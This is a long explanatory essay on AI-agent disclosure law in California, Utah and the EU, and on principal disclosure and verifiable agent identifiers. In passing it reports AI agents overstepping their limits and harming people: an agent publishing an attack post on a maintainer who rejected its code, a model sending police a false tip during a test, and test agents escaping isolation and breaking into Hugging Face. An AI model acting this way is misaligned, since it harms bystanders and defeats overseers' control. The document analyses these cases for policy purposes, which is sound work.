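*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI debt collectors were substantially worse than human ones at getting borrowers to repay. Replacing the AI with people after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment. The experiment did not compare disclosed AI with undisclosed AI, so the borrowers may have been reacting to how well the AI argued rather than to knowing it was an AI. Still, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people break promises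 to computers more easily than promises to humans, and this might apply to promises to repay.

A fourfold or fivefold drop in success, like the one in the sales calls, is therefore plausible when an agent rings people at home to ask for money, because they lose little by refusing. Such a drop is much less likely when an agent rings a restaurant to book a table. Taking bookings is part of the employee's job, an empty table costs her employer money, and she doesn't need to find the caller knowledgeable or warm. She may be brisker and check the time more carefully, but the customer should still get the table.

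## What disclosure laws require of AI agents

If disclosing that a sales bot is a bot cuts its sales by four-fifths, its owner has an obvious reason not to disclose it. Several American states and the European Union therefore require some disclosures. The state laws mostly protect consumers from businesses that use bots. The EU's rule covers nearly any AI system that deals directly with people, including an agent that calls a restaurant for a customer. Neither approach does much for people whom an agent affects without contacting them.

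### California's test of intent

The oldest of the American laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), or SB 1001, which took effect in July 2019. It applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California, but only if the user has an "intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" and the purpose of "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". The user must also be trying to bring about a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

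The law is much narrower because it applies only when someone intends to deceive people about the content of what a bot says. Suppose a mattress shop runs a chatbot that calls itself Amy and pretends to be human. If Amy quotes the right prices, the shop has misled its customers about who is talking but arguably not about anything Amy tells them. The shop more clearly breaks the law if Amy claims to have slept on the mattress for years. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), a law firm's comparison of state rules, notes that such intent may often be hard to prove.

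SB 1001 also covers only bots on public websites and apps, so it does not apply to ordinary phone calls. The calls Google demonstrated with Duplex a few months before the governor signed the bill would have been legal under it. The law does apply to small websites, so a deceptive bot on a small shop's site can break it. It defines an "online platform" as one with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, but uses the term only to exempt companies that provide services such as web hosting.

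The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) describes an older California rule for automated phone calls. Before a machine plays a recorded message, a live person has to introduce the call, ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the message, and say so if the voice is artificial. The legislature wrote this rule for recordings, and it is unclear whether it applies to an agent that composes its replies during the call.

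SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own. Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), another law firm, expected prosecutors to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. People deceived by a bot probably can't sue under SB 1001 themselves. An article from ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, explains that California courts would look for signs that the legislature meant to allow private lawsuits, but SB 1001 only adds its duties to those in other laws.

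No prosecutor seems to have publicly enforced SB 1001 in more than seven years. Companies may be complying with it, but the law is also easy to ignore because it requires proof of two deceptive purposes and probably gives the deceived person no right to sue.

### The failure of AB 410

In 2025 California Assemblymember Lori Wilson tried to replace the test of intent with a plain duty to disclose. Her bill, AB 410, would have covered bots that communicate autonomously and that a reasonable person could take for human. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 410* (2025), anyone using such a bot would have had to make sure it identified itself in its first message, answered truthfully when asked, and did not otherwise mislead people about what it was. Prosecutors could have sought up to $1,000 per violation.

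Microsoft supported the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a rule for all chatbots, rather than just deceptive ones, would violate the First Amendment. Another group, Oakland Privacy, worried about the anonymity of whistleblowers who might use bots. One of its members had built a bot that posted a notice whenever a local council planned to discuss surveillance technology. The bill would hardly have affected that bot, which was openly a bot, but a whistleblower's bot might need to conceal more.

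The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill would leave bots free to discuss anything, and that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. It accepted that the bill might still infringe free speech where a bot closely follows one person's message. Lamo and Calo raised much the same concern about an artist's account.

The California Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee held it back on August 29, 2025, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). Another tracker's page, GovBuddy's *AB 410* (2025), still listed the bill with the Senate Appropriations Committee in late August 2026. The two-year session has since ended, so the bill has almost certainly lapsed.

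California has regulated companion chatbots more strictly. The National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) explains that SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, lets private individuals sue. But the law covers systems that can sustain a relationship over many conversations, and Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* notes that it excludes customer-service bots. It mostly protects people who chose to talk to an AI, so a stranger who gets an unexpected message from somebody's agent has weaker rights.

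### Utah and the duty to answer

The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a supplier, broadly a business that deals with consumers, to disclose that it is using generative AI if a consumer asks. The question must be "clear and unambiguous". Asking "Am I talking to a real person?" meets that standard, but remarking that the replies are very quick probably doesn't.

Utah requires members of licensed occupations, such as doctors, to disclose their use of generative AI without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions, such as collecting health data or giving legal or medical advice that someone might reasonably rely on for a major decision. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* explains that the original law required regulated businesses to disclose generative AI at the start of any consumer interaction. The legislature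 narrowed this requirement in 2025 and also postponed the law's expiry to July 2027.

The 2025 changes also created a safe harbour, under which the state cannot bring an enforcement action for a missing disclosure if the AI clearly identifies itself at the start of the interaction and throughout it. Anyone who breaks the rules without this protection risks a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. A court can also order the business to hand over money it received and pay people it injured.

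A duty to answer does little for someone who has no reason to ask, but the safe harbour partly makes up for this by giving businesses a reason to disclose early, even though most aren't required to. A business that discloses only when asked has to make sure its bot recognises every clear question and replies truthfully. If it instead displays "AI assistant" at the top of the chat throughout, it no longer risks a fine for a missed question.

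### Who counts as a consumer

Maine and New Jersey require disclosure even if no one asks. DLA Piper reports that in Maine, anyone who uses a bot in trade or commerce with a consumer must disclose it if the consumer might otherwise think it human. The rule applies whatever the business intended, so it avoids the main obstacle to enforcing SB 1001. A plaintiff also doesn't have to prove that the bot misled or injured anyone. New Jersey requires disclosure at the start of an interaction, but only for the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate.

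Under federal law, which applies in every state, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a hidden chatbot as a deceptive practice if people don't expect it and knowing about it would probably affect which products they buy or how they use them. This could cover a company whose sales calls depend on customers not knowing that the caller is a bot. The drop in sales that Luo and colleagues measured would be good evidence that customers care whether the caller is a bot.

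Most of these rules are written to protect consumers who deal with a business's bot. When a customer sends an agent to book a table, the restaurant's employee is the one dealing with a bot. If the restaurant used an AI to answer its phone, Utah's law would entitle a customer to ask whether they were talking to an AI. The employee has no matching right to ask about the customer's agent, because the employee is not a consumer and the customer is not a supplier.

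Legislators had some reason to start with consumers, who usually know less than the companies they deal with and have less legal help. But a small restaurant may face an agent built by one of the world's largest companies, and may get more calls from agents in a week than any one consumer gets in a year. A law that protects only buyers will therefore often protect the side that needs it less.

### Europe's rule for providers

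Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty applies whether or not anything is being sold or anyone intends to deceive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on July 20, explain how the Commission interprets this duty. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

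The duty has four conditions:

1. The system must be an AI system. An ordinary out-of-office reply does not count.
2. The provider must intend it to interact with people, which means a two-way exchange of information or actions. A spam filter does not do this, and neither does a gate that opens when it recognises a face.
3. The interaction must be direct. If a customer-service worker uses an AI to help write her replies, the customer is dealing with her.
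4. There must be a human being on the other side. Software that exchanges data only with other software falls outside the rule.

A company avoids the third condition only if people properly reviewed and sent the messages and mainly conducted the conversation. It is not enough that a person could have checked them. A clerk who approves 300 messages an hour while an AI handles the replies would probably not meet this standard, so those messages would need a label.

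Paragraph 31 of the guidelines applies these conditions to agents. It covers an agent that can interact with the person who instructs it or with anyone else while it carries out a task, such as making a booking, managing correspondence or negotiating a contract. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts.

A provider often can't predict whom a general-purpose agent will interact with. In that case, the European Commission wants the provider to build disclosure into the agent and instruct it to identify itself wherever it is "reasonably likely" to interact with a person. This works much better for third parties than a rule about customers, since an agent asked to compare prices on websites may end up emailing a shopkeeper.

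American states mostly put the duty on whoever uses the bot, whereas Article 50(1) puts it on the provider. Someone who sends an agent to book a birthday dinner has no duty under this rule, but the agent's provider must make sure the restaurant learns it is dealing with an AI. The guidelines require this throughout the system's life, whoever is using it. Gausen and colleagues found that one line of instructions could stop models from disclosing that they were AI. A provider that let its customers switch off disclosure so easily would have trouble showing it had complied.

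### What counts as telling someone

A provider does not have to disclose that a system is an AI when this is already obvious, but the European Commission reads this exception very narrowly. An average member of the system's foreseeable audience must have "almost no doubt left" that it is an AI. The fact that most people have heard of chatbots is not enough. The exception can cover a coding assistant sold only to professional developers or a character in a single-player video game, but not a lifelike robot pet.

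The provider cannot rely on the exception if children, elderly people or people with disabilities may encounter the system and find it less obvious that they are dealing with an AI. This means the exception won't cover almost any agent that phones the public. This strictness seems right, because people often fail to recognise AI writing and scripted AI voices.

The guidelines also list formats that are not enough by themselves:

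- A statement that appears only in the terms and conditions, in a web address or in documentation.
- A watermark or other marking that only software can read.
- An ambiguous word such as "assistant".
- A general notice such as "Services on this website use AI".
- A technical description such as "this system uses LLMs".

On the phone, the agent should say at the start that it is an AI. A distinctive tone can accompany this announcement but cannot replace it, and neither can the word "assistant" or a notice in the terms and conditions. These exclusions would stop a company from technically complying without telling people that they are dealing with an AI. A receptionist who hears "Hello, I'm Sam, Mr Patel's assistant" will assume Sam is a person, and people don't read the terms and conditions of someone else's agent.

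One prominent notice is usually enough, but the agent must give it to each new person. If the restaurant employee hands the phone to her manager, the manager should hear it too. The agent must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice, complaints handling and AI companionship, but it warns against showing banners so often that people stop noticing them.

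National authorities will do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's FAQ *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the rule can complain to an authority, even if they never dealt with the agent. A complaint may lead to a fine, but the fine does not compensate the person who complained.

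### Does disclosure protect the company?

Under SB 1001, a person who discloses a bot is not liable "under this section", but the law expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. If the mattress shop labels Amy as a bot and Amy then lies about the mattress, disclosure gives the shop a defence to a claim under SB 1001 but not to one for false advertising.

Utah's safe harbour protects businesses that disclose, but only from enforcement of the duty to disclose. If a chatbot labelled as AI promises a refund that the shop later refuses to pay, the label does not excuse the broken promise. The Utah Code separately prevents the shop from defending itself against a consumer-protection charge by arguing that the AI made the statement. The chapter also leaves people's other legal remedies intact.

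The safe harbour therefore protects a business that discloses its AI only from the penalty for hiding it. It doesn't let the shop escape responsibility for what its chatbot said merely because customers knew they were talking to a chatbot. Knowing that would not have told them that the promise of a refund was false.

Recital 137 of the EU's AI Act, part of its introductory text, likewise says that meeting the transparency duties does not show that a use of AI is lawful. The European Commission gives the example of emotion-detection systems, which the Act largely bans in workplaces. An employer can't make a banned system legal by telling its staff about it. Consumer-protection and data-protection law still apply to an agent that has identified itself.

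A New York bill on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, such as doctors, is even more explicit. Under the amended version, operators "shall not waive or disclaim liability under this section" by telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, according to the law firm Dechert. New York has not enacted the bill. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that senators amended it in May 2026 and sent it to the Rules Committee in June.

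None of these provisions specifies who pays when an agent injures someone. A court could treat a disclosure as evidence that the injured person should have been more careful. But a company can't argue that these legislatures meant disclosure to settle who pays, and the text of their laws suggests they did not.

### The three cases under these laws

The table applies California's SB 1001, Utah's law and the EU's Article 50(1) to the restaurant, the Philadelphia tip and the driverless taxi. The EU entries show what would apply if the same events had happened in Europe.

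| Third party | California | Utah | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant employee whom a customer's agent phones | No disclosure required: the call is not online | None required: the customer is not a supplier | Required |
| Diners who can't get a table because the agent booked five | None | None | None |
| Police who read the false tip | None: no sale or vote | None: no consumer transaction | Probably required |
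| Person whom a false tip names | None | None | None |
| Pedestrian who meets a driverless taxi | None | None | Probably none |

The two systems differ most clearly on the restaurant call. The guidelines explicitly mention bookings, and a spoken announcement at the start of the call would satisfy the part of the rule that requires disclosing that the caller is an AI. In California, SB 1001 might apply if the agent used the restaurant's online chat instead of the phone. Even then, an agent that pretended to be human and made one honest booking would probably not break the law, because it would not have lied about the booking. It would be easier to prosecute a case in which the agent assured five restaurants that the same party was coming.

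Under EU law, the Philadelphia tip probably needed an AI label. The European Commission accepts that an interaction can begin with AI content that prompts a human response, and it expects an agent's email to carry an AI label at the top. In the tip, the model asked the police to get in touch, and anyone building an agent that fills in web forms should expect people to read some of the forms. The tip is a less certain case because a web form carries information in one direction, and the model left the contact fields empty, so the police could not have replied.

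The Act excludes some research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, and a test on a live police website seems to be one. Anthropic could argue that it was only running a test, but its better argument would be that it had not meant the model to contact anyone. Even so, the duty to build in disclosure exists partly because providers can't foresee every contact.

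The guidelines discuss the police at some length, but mostly as users of AI. Police may use an undercover AI without revealing it if the law authorises this, but an AI hotline that takes crime reports from the public must identify itself as an AI. A witness therefore has a clear right to know that the police are using an AI, while the right of the police to know that a "witness" is an AI depends on the general rule.

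None of these laws gives the person named in a false tip a right to be told, because the agent never dealt with her. In the EU she could complain to an authority about a missing label, but she would first have to find out about the tip. If the label was there, she would have no complaint under Article 50(1), even though the accusation was false.

### Does a driverless car interact with pedestrians?

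The European Commission defines interaction broadly. It can be physical, consist of actions instead of words, and happen in public spaces. If a pedestrian steps towards the kerb, a self-driving taxi slows, and she crosses in response, they have arguably had a short two-way exchange, because each reacted to what the other did.

But the provider must also intend the system to interact with people, and the exchange must have a "genuine conversational or responsive character". A self-driving taxi is meant to carry passengers, and it responds to pedestrians mainly by avoiding them. The Commission's examples include humanoid robots and robots that work alongside people, but no vehicles. If braking for someone were enough, an AI-controlled lift door that reopens for a passenger might also count as interacting with him.

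The argument is stronger for a car with an external display. A car that shows "Stopping" to a waiting pedestrian is communicating with her, as its maker plainly intended. Oddly, a company could then avoid the duty to disclose by leaving off the signal that helps pedestrians most, though complying would only require adding a label.

If the car does interact, the company could argue that the empty driver's seat makes the AI obvious. The guidelines treat visible machinery as a sign of obviousness, but the exception for obvious AI is not available where children or blind people, who also use the streets, might not realise that they are dealing with one. The argument would fail altogether for a private car with somebody at the wheel.

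Article 2(2) of the Act is a more basic obstacle, because it exempts some AI from most of the Act's rules, including Article 50. The exemption covers high-risk AI used as a safety component in products under certain older EU laws, including those on approving motor vehicles. The software that drives a taxi is probably exempt. Any duty to label driverless cars is therefore more likely to come from vehicle regulations, such as the UN's draft rules on turquoise lamps, than from Article 50(1).

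Pedestrians may not lose much from this. Disclosing a vehicle's status has done little to change how they cross, and a regulator that understands vehicles is better able to decide what a light should mean and when it should come on. But it means that a law protecting people from being misled by a chatbot does not cover bystanders, the third parties most exposed to physical injury.

### What agents did before the EU rule applied

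Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents in their index. Platforms for building agents generally left disclosure to the businesses using them. That arrangement fits American law better than Article 50(1), which requires providers to design disclosure into the system. A business that has an agent developed and puts it into service under its own name can also become a provider, so both the business and the platform company may sometimes have duties.

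These figures do not show that 21 agents are breaking EU law. The index describes the agents as of December 31, 2025, seven months before the duty applied, and their makers may have changed them since. It is also based on public documents, not tests of how the agents behaved, so it could miss an agent that identifies itself in every email but whose maker never documented this. And because the index covers only general-purpose agents, it provides little information about specialised systems that make phone calls all day.

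Agents also differ in how they present themselves to websites. A browser normally identifies itself to each site with a short line of text. Six of the 30 agents used text resembling Chrome's, along with internet addresses like those of home or office users, so their visits looked like ordinary human traffic. Only seven published stable details that would let a website recognise them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent also attached a digital signature to each request, which a site can check against a published key.

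Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves to websites. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity has argued that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for a user, and so need not follow the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. But agents, unlike human assistants, can visit thousands of shops at once, and a shop may reasonably want to treat them differently for that reason.

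Article 50(1) mostly does not cover this dispute, because the agent is not dealing with a person. Suppose the agent reserves its five tables through the restaurants' booking software instead of by phone. If the software handles everything, nobody is told that an AI made the bookings, and the law requires no disclosure. The restaurants and the other diners lose just as much as if the agent had phoned.

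Saying "I am an AI" would be useless to the booking software, which needs a signal it can read and check in order to limit how many tables one agent holds or ask for a deposit. The European Commission encourages agents to carry verifiable credentials, but presents them as a way to inform people. Software that deals only with other software has no duty to carry them, even though the restaurant and its diners suffer the consequences.

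## Disclosing who is behind an agent

An AI agent can truthfully disclose that it is an AI, book a table, and still leave the restaurant with nobody to bill if no one turns up. To recover its money, the restaurant needs a principal disclosure, which identifies the person the agent acts for. To correct the booking or stop further calls, it needs a recourse disclosure, which gives it a way to make those requests. A "self-driving" label can help a company defend itself against a person it injures, but with principal and recourse disclosures the injured person would know where to complain.

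### Who pays for twenty lunches?

Human agents can cause the same problem, and the common law of agency resolves it according to what the third party knew when it made the contract. Suppose Priya asks her assistant, Tom, to order 20 lunches from a restaurant at $15 each. The restaurant delivers them, but nobody pays the $300. The table is based on the third *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the American law that Riedl and Desai use as their source.

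| What Tom tells the restaurant | What the law calls Priya | Who owes the restaurant $300 |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm ordering for Priya" | A disclosed principal | Priya |
| "I'm ordering for a client" | An unidentified principal | Priya, and also Tom unless he and the restaurant agreed otherwise |
| Nothing, so he seems to be ordering for himself | An undisclosed principal | Tom, and usually also Priya |

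If Tom tells the restaurant he is acting for Priya, it can check whether she pays her bills before it starts cooking. If he doesn't name her, the restaurant is relying on him, so he has to pay if she doesn't. Human agents therefore have a good reason to say whom they work for.

Now suppose Tom mistakenly orders 200 lunches, which cost $3,000. If Priya led the restaurant to think he could place orders that large, for instance by giving him the title of events manager, she has to pay under a rule called apparent authority. If she didn't, the restaurant can sue Tom, because someone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that he has the authority to do so.

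### Why the restaurant can't sue the software

If Priya sends an AI agent instead of Tom, the restaurant can't sue the agent, because software is not a legal person. An article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) argues that making it one would not be enough, because this would let the restaurant name the agent in a lawsuit without providing a representative, any assets or a way to shut the agent down.

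This matters mainly when the agent hasn't named Priya, since otherwise the restaurant can send her the bill. A court might well treat the software as Priya's tool and the order as hers, but the restaurant would have to find her first, and it couldn't make Tom pay in the meantime. In the case of the 200 lunches, the restaurant might find Priya and learn that she asked for only 20. Disclosing the principal is therefore more important for AI agents than for human ones, because a human agent who hides the principal becomes liable himself.

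Riedl and Desai think online payment systems already solve much of this problem. A shop asks for a card before it sends anything, and the bank vouches for the buyer. If an agent buys the wrong thing or pays too much, the bank can often reverse the payment. Riedl and Desai cite a real shopping bot that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs. But reversing a payment helps Priya more than it helps a restaurant that has already cooked 200 lunches.

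Riedl and Desai see a bigger gap where agents make promises before anybody pays. Some bots reserve restaurant tables in order to resell them. If a table stays empty and the restaurant has no card details, it can pursue only the bot's developer, and only if it can identify them. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to treat naming the principal as part of being honest. They add that courts may hold developers liable for agents that hide whom they work for. That liability would put the developer in Tom's position and give it the same reason to disclose.

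### Europe's duty to name the principal

In its guidelines, the European Commission already expects agents that deal with people to name their principals, so that people know where an action came from, who delegated the authority for it and who is accountable for the consequences. The duty still applies if the agent works through a chain of other agents and only the last one speaks to a person.

The duty to disclose the principal has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI, because it appears only in the non-binding guidelines and not in Article 50(1) of the AI Act. A court could decide that naming the principal is good practice but not required by the Act. The guidelines' paragraph on agents also doesn't specify how precisely the agent must identify the principal. If an agent told a restaurant only "I'm calling for a customer," the restaurant wouldn't know who the principal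 was or whom to bill.

Naming only the customer can also mislead. Suppose an agent says "I'm ordering for Priya" and a software fault turns 20 lunches into 200. The restaurant would take the problem to Priya, who did nothing wrong, instead of the company whose product failed. If that company then told the restaurant to take the matter up with Priya, it would be using the disclosure to shift blame onto her. An agent should therefore identify its provider as well as its principal.

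### How a restaurant could check

A false name is worse than none, because the restaurant may bill a stranger. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a proposal by the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and others, points out that an attacker can copy any name an agent sends as plain text. So the restaurant needs something its software can verify.

Digital signatures can show who is behind an agent. The agent's provider signs messages with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to forge one. A registered identifier works like a company number and leads to a register entry with the provider's public key and contact details. A credential is a signed statement of what the agent may do and for whom. The European Commission suggests that agents could use the EU's Digital Identity Wallets, which can store electronic proof of an agent's identity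 and authority.

Suppose Priya wants a table for four at eight o'clock, and the restaurant takes bookings through software. A system that combined these tools could work as follows:

1. Priya uses her wallet to give the agent a credential. It allows the agent to book one table for tonight and pay a deposit of up to $40.
2. The agent writes the booking request and adds its identifier, the credential and the time. The provider's system signs the whole message with its private key.
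3. The restaurant's software looks up the identifier, finds the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if somebody has changed "four" to "forty" along the way. The software also rejects old messages, in case somebody has copied an earlier request and sent it again.
4. The software checks that the credential is genuine, that it covers this booking and that Priya hasn't cancelled it.
5. The restaurant accepts the booking and keeps the signed request. If nobody turns up, it can show whose agent made the booking and who authorised it.

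The signatures that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already attaches to its requests allow only the third step. They show a website that the request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which customer sent it.

Even the full system would not stop the agent from booking five tables, because each restaurant would see a valid credential for one table. To prevent this, the wallet or another service would have to mark the credential as used after the first booking. An employee can't check a signature over the phone, so the agent would also have to send the restaurant a message it could verify.

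Chan and his co-authors also want identifiers for each running copy of an AI system. Thousands of copies may run at once, and someone who complains about one needs to be able to say which. Identifying the copy also matters for liability if a criminal has hijacked only one. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that training agents to behave well is useful but not enough, and that society also needs protocols and systems outside the agents.

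In GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, written before the EU rules took effect, Chan argued that the Act probably requires verifiable labels on agents' web requests, such as online payments, and on what they do in a browser. He reasoned that Article 50 requires companies to mark AI outputs and that actions are plausibly outputs. On this reading, the requirement would cover an agent that deals only with booking software. But the Commission says the duty to mark outputs covers synthetic images, video, audio and text, and a payment doesn't fit easily into that list.

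Chan warns that people may ignore labels if most online content comes from AI. This is less of a problem for an identifier, because software checks it and a person needs to look at it only when something has gone wrong.

### A known AI with an unknown owner

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit its volunteers' workload. Shambaugh had also written up this task for people who were learning to program. The agent responded with a blog post attacking him and linked to it in the discussion (Willison, 2026).

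Shambaugh knew that an AI had written the 1,100-word "rant" about him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that he therefore understood it did not come from an obsessive human who might want to hurt him physically. Status disclosure helped him in this respect, but it didn't tell him who could take the post down, and he described the agent as "untraceable". He writes that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog.

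The operator came forward after six days, but anonymously. In messages that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had set up the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, and denied telling it to attack him or reading the post before it went up. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

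Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. He thinks which of these is true matters less than people suppose, since in each case somebody could damage a stranger's reputation with little effort and without being traced.

If the operator's name had been available, Shambaugh could have demanded on the first day that the operator take down the post, or considered suing for defamation. The operator might also have supervised the agent more closely, though one case can't show that. A recourse disclosure could have helped Shambaugh without revealing the name, if it had led to someone able to pause the agent. After the operator made contact, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and it soon became inactive on GitHub, which hosts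 the project.

### Anonymity, forgery and concealment

An agent's principal sometimes has a good reason to stay anonymous. People can phone a clinic to ask about a test without giving their names. If every agent had to name its principal, a woman who relies on an agent because she can't speak clearly would lose that freedom. The Commission's paragraph on agents has no exception for simple enquiries, though the Commission says elsewhere in its guidelines that disclosures should be proportionate.

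It would be better to make principals traceable without always revealing their names. A design described by AI Frontiers, an online publication, ties agents to humans while limiting the data they disclose. The clinic could learn that the agent acts for a real person, while the wallet's issuer keeps that person's name and releases it only for a good reason, such as a court order. An agent that orders 200 lunches should have to name its principal at once, because the restaurant is giving the principal credit.

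This protection depends on the issuer. Hackers and governments would want a list of who sent which agent where, and marking Priya's credential as used could create a record of where she eats. The issuer should therefore keep as little data as possible and delete it soon, even if that makes some old complaints impossible to trace.

Signatures make it hard for a stranger to impersonate a known agent, but they don't show whether a message is honest. A thief can steal a key, and a fraudster can register a company with no assets and sign every message correctly. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a register of agents that borrows from company law, including the power of courts to look past a company and hold its owners liable.

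Some agents will not identify themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement before it knew OpenAI was responsible. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI reported on July 21 that its agents had carried it out.

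Those agents exploited security flaws, so a rule that agents must show a credential would not have kept them out. To trace an attack like this, investigators need the provider's own records of what its agents did. Identifiers work better for ordinary traffic, where a website can be more cautious with agents that lack them. For example, a restaurant could demand a deposit from any agent that doesn't identify who sent it.

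### Amazon and Perplexity

Identification also lets a platform shut out its competitors' agents. Before the AI company Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity then declined to send a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's shopping assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity accused Amazon in reply of wanting to suppress a rival that threatened its income from advertising and upselling.

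On March 9, 2026, a district judge sided with Amazon and barred Perplexity's agents from its site. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the agent sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send instructions back to the user's computer and never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court therefore held that the user was probably the one who "accessed" Amazon, with the agent's help. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

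The ruling does not give agents a right to hide. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person", but also warning that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as tort claims. The court added that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. A provider whose servers contacted Amazon directly might also lose a similar case.

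If other courts adopt this reasoning, responsibility will move from providers to users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the customers instead. Perplexity decided how its agent identifies itself to Amazon, and a customer who asked the agent to buy batteries is unlikely to know how it does so. This is another reason for an agent to identify its provider as well as its customer.

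Perplexity had little reason to identify an assistant that Amazon would then block. If regulators want agents to identify themselves, they need to limit what dominant platforms can do with that information. A small restaurant can be allowed to refuse agents because diners can go elsewhere. Amazon sells its own products and competes with many of the businesses that might build shopping agents, so it should need a good reason to refuse them, such as fraud or a security risk.

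### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would combine identification with a right of access. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Under the bill, users could appoint an agent to shop or manage accounts for them on large platforms. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), Warner's June draft defined these as platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. A platform would have to admit registered agents on fair terms and could not favour its own. In return, the agents' providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules.

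A federal standards agency would also identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and what its user had authorised. The draft called for credentials limited in scope that the user can revoke, much like the one Priya gives her agent. Comet controls the user's own browser, but under the bill agents would enter through a separate interface, where a platform can recognise them and stop those that cause harm.

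The bill would do less for other third parties. A restaurant with its own website is not a large platform, and the draft gave an agent's records to its user, not to the people the agent deals with. Proof that somebody authorised an agent also doesn't establish who will pay. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when a properly identified agent makes a mistake. The restaurant with 200 unwanted lunches would still have to argue those questions in court.

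### Number plates for agents

Number plates on cars make people traceable without displaying their names. Pedestrians rarely read them, but after a collision, a witness or a camera may have recorded the plate, and the police can use it to find the vehicle's registered keeper. Drivers know this, so a plate can discourage them from speeding off even when nobody is looking at it.

A license plate also gives a company little excuse to blame the person its car hits. The plate doesn't warn her of anything, so nobody could sensibly argue that she accepted a risk by reading it. An agent's identifier has the same advantage, and it can help people who never see it. If the false tip to the Philadelphia police had carried an identifier, detectives who doubted the tip could have traced it to Anthropic in July, as could a lawyer for anyone it named. But the identifier would have helped only if somebody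 had checked the message.

Agents are harder to register than cars because they can split, merge or exist for only a fraction of a second. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that somebody has to work out which AI did what before a court can hold anyone liable. An agent may also pass parts of a task to agents built by other companies. Srinivasan (2026) argues that lawmakers should require systems for tracing these handoffs before serious harms force courts to improvise.

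For many complaints, though, the person harmed doesn't need to know which copy of the agent acted. A number plate identifies a car's keeper even if several people drive it, and the keeper can then be asked who was driving. A restaurant could likewise complain to the company that signed the booking, and that company would have to find out which copy or subcontractor caused the problem.

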